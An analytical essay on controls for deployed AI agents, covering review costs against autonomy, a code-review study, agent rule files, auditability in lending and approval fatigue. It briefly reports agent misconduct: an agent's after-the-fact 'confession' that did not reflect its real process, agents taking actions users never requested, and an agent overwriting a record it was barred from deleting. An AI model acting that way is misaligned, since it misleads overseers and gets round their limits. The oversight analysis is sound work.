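The comparison with cloud computing supports delay less than it seems to. Many of the controls that cloud companies had to develop, such as temporary keys and detailed permissions, already exist and also work for agents. Agents choose their own steps, whereas a cloud server mostly does what its programs specify. Companies can also increase the potential harm much faster with agents, because a change in permissions can turn a drafting tool into one that sends payments. The eventual success of cloud computing doesn't show that the delay was harmless, since nobody can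 observe how the industry would have developed with better controls from the start.

### How to tell sensible sequencing from neglect

The best evidence would be the dates when each agent received each kind of authority and when the matching control started working. Most surveys instead record whether a company has any controls.

Suppose two companies each deploy an invoice agent on 1 January and finish its payment controls on 1 March. The first lets its agent only draft payments until 10 March, while the second lets its agent send them from the first day. In a February survey, both would say they use agents without full payment controls, but only the second would have put its money at risk.

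A company can sensibly postpone an alarm for unusual behaviour until it has data on what is normal. Postponing a spending limit or a separate backup is much harder to defend, because these are cheap and the danger is well known. The 25% who reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions are unlikely to be following a careful plan, since a company can't match its controls to an agent's permissions if it has lost track of them.

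If companies are learning, they should also respond to a failure by fixing the weakness or reducing the agent's authority. VentureBeat's surveys give mixed evidence of this. The companies whose agents had failed customers were the most likely to remove human review, which looks like neglect, but by August fewer companies allowed or planned unreviewed changes. The surveys had different respondents each month, so neither result shows how a particular company reacted to a failure.

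Before deployment, a company can decide which controls must work before the agent gets each new permission, then check whether it keeps to that sequence. The invoice agent, for example, might need working logs before it reads any accounts and a tested daily limit before it makes its first payment. If a control is late and managers grant the permission anyway, the company is no longer following the sequence.

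## Do stronger controls lower the return from agents or raise it?

Some controls raise the return and others lower it. In the cost model of approval, a company gains from limiting the damage an agent can do and from making its actions cheaper to check. But approval requests that nobody reads take time and prevent very little. The evidence from companies is scarce and comes mostly from software development, and it doesn't compare similar companies that differ only in their controls.

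### What the cost model implies

Suppose again that a review costs $2, the expected harm per unreviewed action is $1.60, and *b*, which measures how strongly errors spread, is 1.5. The table shows how different controls change the best level of autonomy and the cost per action, excluding the price of the control itself.

| What the control does | Best autonomy | Cost per action | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
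| No new control | 8% | $1.98 | |
| Halves the expected harm to $0.80, for example through a lower payment limit | 50% | $1.70 | $0.28 |
| Reduces *b* to 0.5, for example through an automatic stop | 25% | $1.95 | $0.03 |
| Halves the review cost to $1, for example through a clearer approval screen | 0% | $1.00 | $0.98 |

A control that halves the harm saves 28 cents per action, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. Most of the saving comes from reviewing fewer actions. A company that buys the control but keeps autonomy at 8% saves only 7.5 cents.

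Reviewing less also lets more errors through. Errors cost 15 cents per action at 8% autonomy and 70 cents at 50% autonomy with the new control. The company still gains because it spends 83 cents less on review, but if the errors hurt its customers, those customers are worse off than before it added the control.

Cheaper review instead lowers autonomy, because the company should now have people review every action, but it cuts the company's cost by almost half. This is the most valuable improvement in the table, and a company that judged its progress by how few actions people review would miss it.

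An automatic stop saves little here because the agent does little unreviewed work. If the expected harm were $0.60, the same stop would raise the best level of autonomy from 78% to 100% and save 56 cents per action. Stops and daily limits are therefore most useful for agents that already do much of their work alone.

The savings from different controls can't simply be added together. Once review costs $1, also halving the harm saves less than one additional cent. A vendor's estimate of what its product saves could therefore be right for a company with few controls but far too high for one that already has several. Darapaneni and colleagues cite elaborate review of low-stakes actions as an example of misplaced spending.

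### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at one software company when output grew quickly. It covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses and does not limit its engineers' use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

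The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Output barely changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more.

Some of the doubling came from other changes at the company. To isolate AI's effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave smaller average effects, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

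Developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then it came to about $19 per pull request, not counting the engineers' time.

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

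| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

People still reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. People reviewed about 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. To keep reviewing 89%, people would have had to review about 30% more pull requests than they did. To keep commenting on 39%, they would have had to comment on nearly twice as many as they did.

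Review also slowed the work that went through it. After the target was announced, pull requests the company labelled AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay probably came more from overloaded reviewers than from extra repairs. The company kept up by letting more code skip human review, and late in the study it began approving some changes automatically.

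### Did the quality of the code hold?

The results for quality are reassuring at first sight. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%. The share that undid an earlier change (reverts) also fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were not disproportionately likely to submit a bug fix in the same project.

These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is how He and colleagues interpret them, but much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. A high merge rate means little if reviewers have become more lenient. People revert a change only when they notice a problem and decide to undo the change rather than repair it, and fewer people were now reading the code closely.

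Rapid growth can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose developers undo 2% of changes, three months after merging them, and the number of changes doubles in that time. Reverts then equal only 1% of current changes, even though the code is no better.

The increase in bug fixes gives some reason for concern. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults. Some of the increase may also come from AI tools writing clearer pull request titles, which make bug fixes easier to identify. Security flaws and code that is hard to maintain may take years to appear in these figures.

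The study can't show whether stronger review would have raised or lowered the return, because the whole company changed its review practices over the same period. Keeping the old rate of human review would probably have slowed output, but nobody knows how many faults it would have caught. The company could find out by assigning human reviewers to a random sample of the changes that now skip human review, then comparing later faults in the reviewed and unreviewed changes. Most companies should also expect a smaller gain in output, since this one had generous budgets and many new projects. The gain was about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which could have been due to chance.

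### Written rules for coding agents

Some controls cost very little. A team can write files, stored alongside its code, that tell agents which conventions to follow, such as running a standard check before treating a task as finished. These files are often a few pages of Markdown, a simple text format. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) returns to the open-source projects in Agarwal and colleagues' earlier study of coding agents and separates those with such files from those without. The table covers projects that showed no sign of using AI before they adopted agents.

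| Change after adopting agents | Without AI configuration files | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Warnings of possible defects | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines of code added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Projects without the files gained more commits and projects with them gained more lines, so speed was similar overall. If the files caused the difference in complexity, a few pages of text would remove about half of the extra complexity at almost no cost.

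The study doesn't establish that they did. Teams that write rules for agents may also test and review their code more carefully, or use better models. The projects with configuration files were already more popular and more active.

The timing is an even bigger problem, because the researchers checked for the files in November 2025, at the end of the study period. Only 3.8% of the projects in the right-hand column had such a file before the month they adopted agents, so most wrote their rules in that month or later. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that some teams may have written rules because their code was getting worse, which would make the true benefit larger than it looks. But teams whose agents worked well may also have been more willing to spend time configuring them, which would make the benefit look too large.

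The gap in complexity could also be due to chance. If the files made no difference and the two estimates are independent, their published margins of error imply nearly a one-in-five chance of a gap at least this large. This calculation is rough because both estimates use the same comparison group of projects without agents. The researchers describe their findings as a source of hypotheses, which seems right.

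A company can still test the idea cheaply by adding rule files to a random half of its projects. It would also need to keep the rules up to date, because an old rule can mislead an agent, as the outdated invoice procedure did. In a separate sample of corporate projects, teams never changed 73.8% of these files after first saving them. The files only instruct the agent, so they can't replace permissions that block harmful actions.

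### The companies that report the highest returns

Companies with high returns from AI also report managing more of its risks. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, the 92 high performers were much more likely than other respondents to say their organisations were working to prevent both unauthorised or unintended actions and attacks that use AI to exploit technical weaknesses.

This suggests that extensive controls and high returns can go together, but either could cause the other. A company may add controls because its agents are profitable. In most business functions, high performers are over three times as likely as other companies to be scaling agents, so they have more risks to manage. They are also more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI.

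Measurement could explain part of the pattern too. High performers are twice as likely to have defined processes for measuring what AI achieves. If two companies gain equally from AI but only one measures the gain, that company is more likely to attribute 5% of its EBIT to AI and count as a high performer.

McKinsey's Tara Balakrishnan writes that high performers' advantage "cannot be reduced to budget", but the published comparison doesn't hold budgets constant. It also measures effort rather than results, since a company with a tested payment limit and one with a committee that meets twice a year could both be "working to mitigate" a risk. A better comparison would test whether, among companies with similar spending and similar agents, those that added controls earlier went on to earn more.

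### A ceiling on authority

Controls can also raise the return by letting a company give an agent work that it otherwise couldn't justify. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, argues that a financial institution can defend an agent's authority only as far as it can later explain and reproduce the agent's decisions. If the agent's authority requires more evidence than the institution has kept, Han calls the shortfall the "verifiability gap":

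verifiability gap = verification required − verification available

The evidence gap is zero when the institution has all the evidence it needs, and it needs more as the agent gains authority. If an agent only summarises a loan application, a person still makes the decision and can explain it. But if the agent can reject the application, the lender needs records that would satisfy an auditor months later.

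Suppose an agent that drafts loan decisions saves a lender $300,000 a year. An agent that decides alone would save $800,000, but auditors would accept it only with records that cost $200,000 a year. Switching to that agent and paying for the records would double the net gain, from $300,000 to $600,000. If the records cost more than $500,000 a year, the lender would save more with the drafting agent.

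Han's experiments test whether an institution can reproduce an agent's past decisions, not the proposed ceiling on the agent's authority. In the paper's credit example, a routine model update moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold, so an auditor with only the new model couldn't reproduce the original rejection. This shows why lenders need to keep records, but not that companies limit an agent's authority to match their records.

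Han's argument is more convincing as a rule for companies than as a prediction of their behavior. The surveys of controls suggest that many companies already run agents whose actions they can't fully trace. The ceiling is most likely to matter where an auditor, regulator or customer can demand an explanation. A shop may reasonably accept an occasional $5 refund that it can't explain.

Keeping the evidence also has a cost, which Han calls a "verifiability tax". Saving model versions, tool responses and the messages between agents takes storage and can slow the work. A lender that stores everything its agent read and wrote still can't rerun an old decision if the AI provider has withdrawn the model that made it.

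### Approvals that people click through

Approval is the control most likely to lower the return, because every request takes somebody's time and can delay useful work. Suppose a supplier offers a $100 discount for prompt payment, and one approval in 50 comes too late to get it. The delays cost an average of $2 per approval, which raises the review cost in the earlier example from $2 to $4. The best level of autonomy then rises from 8% to 50%, and the cost per action rises from $1.98 to $3.40.

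People also pay less attention when requests become routine. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that repeated warnings get less attention over time, and that people don't necessarily understand a request just because it appears on the screen. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

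Some people stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of file incidents involving agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and some of these users would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the approval prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. These counts don't show how dangerous automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many similar sessions caused no harm.

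Common ways of reducing permission prompts have their own problems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) explains that each click on "always allow" permanently widens what the agent can do without asking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative commercial agents offer is often an AI reviewer over which users have little or no control.

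*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people supervise an agent better when they set rules in advance. In the study, 113 participants without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second had an AI review the actions. A third set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could allow each kind, forbid it or have the agent ask each time.

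The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who set rules blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions. Their share was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action, and 14.5 points lower than the AI reviewer's. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants in this group had themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

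Yan's counts imply that people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, and people who decided on every action blocked about 60%. Both figures are low for a control that companies often treat as their main safeguard. The participants had no real money at stake, so a trained accounts clerk might do much better. The three systems also differed in several ways, but the experiment suggests that fewer prompts won't automatically make people more careful.

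Reviewers may stop more harmful actions by checking fewer actions, if the company chooses well which ones to send them. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. Reviewers who have to check all 1,000 might stop only six of the harmful ones. Suppose the company instead sends them only the 200 riskiest actions, which include 15 of the harmful ones. If they catch 80% of those 15, they stop 12. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes this kind of screening as the only approach that promises both high security and less fatigue, but found no commercial product that used it.

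Careless approval can make an agent look far cheaper than it is. In the earlier example with an expected harm of $1.60 and a *b* of 1.5, a manager might approve each action in about seven seconds, at a cost of 10 cents, but prevent only 5% of the harm. If missed errors spread like those from unreviewed actions, the company would pay $3.79 per action, compared with $4.00 without review. A company that assumed the manager caught every error would expect to pay 10 cents.

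The same problem limits the benefit of cheaper review. Cutting the cost of a review from $2 to $1 saved 98 cents per action when reviewers caught everything. But if the $1 review prevents less than about 61% of the harm, the company is better off paying $2 for a review that prevents all of it. A company that replaces people with AI reviewers therefore needs to know how much harm the AI reviewers miss, as well as their cost.

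### Controls that only look safe

A control can satisfy an auditor without making the agent safer. Darapaneni and colleagues call it "compliance theatre" when a company follows the required process and passes its audits while the harm continues. They also warn against counting policies written or training delivered instead of results. A company can report more of both without knowing whether its agents make fewer costly mistakes.

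More records may not help either. In Han's model, how well a company can explain a decision depends on the share of the process it recorded, multiplied by how faithfully the records reflect what produced the decision. If the records are half faithful, recording 90% of the process instead of 60% raises the product from 0.30 to 0.45. If they are plausible explanations that the agent wrote afterwards, like the "confession" from PocketOS's agent, the product is zero however many records the company keeps.

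Blocking an action can give false reassurance. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task when someone denies them permission. This is useful if the agent can finish the task without confidential data, but not if the person wanted it to abandon the task. An agent that isn't allowed to delete a customer's record might overwrite it instead, without breaking any permission rule.

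Trusting a control that doesn't work is expensive because it encourages a company to review less. Suppose the company buys a control that it believes will halve the expected harm from $1.60 to $0.80, so it raises autonomy from 8% to 50%. If the control does nothing, the cost per action rises from $1.98 to $2.40, plus the price of the control.

The company can avoid this by testing the control before relaxing review. It could attempt a payment above the agent's limit and confirm that the bank rejects it. To test approvals, it could mix 50 harmful requests, with their payments disabled, into a month's ordinary ones. If the approvers stop only 20, the control catches 40% of the harmful requests, and the company can use that figure to decide how much the agent may do alone.
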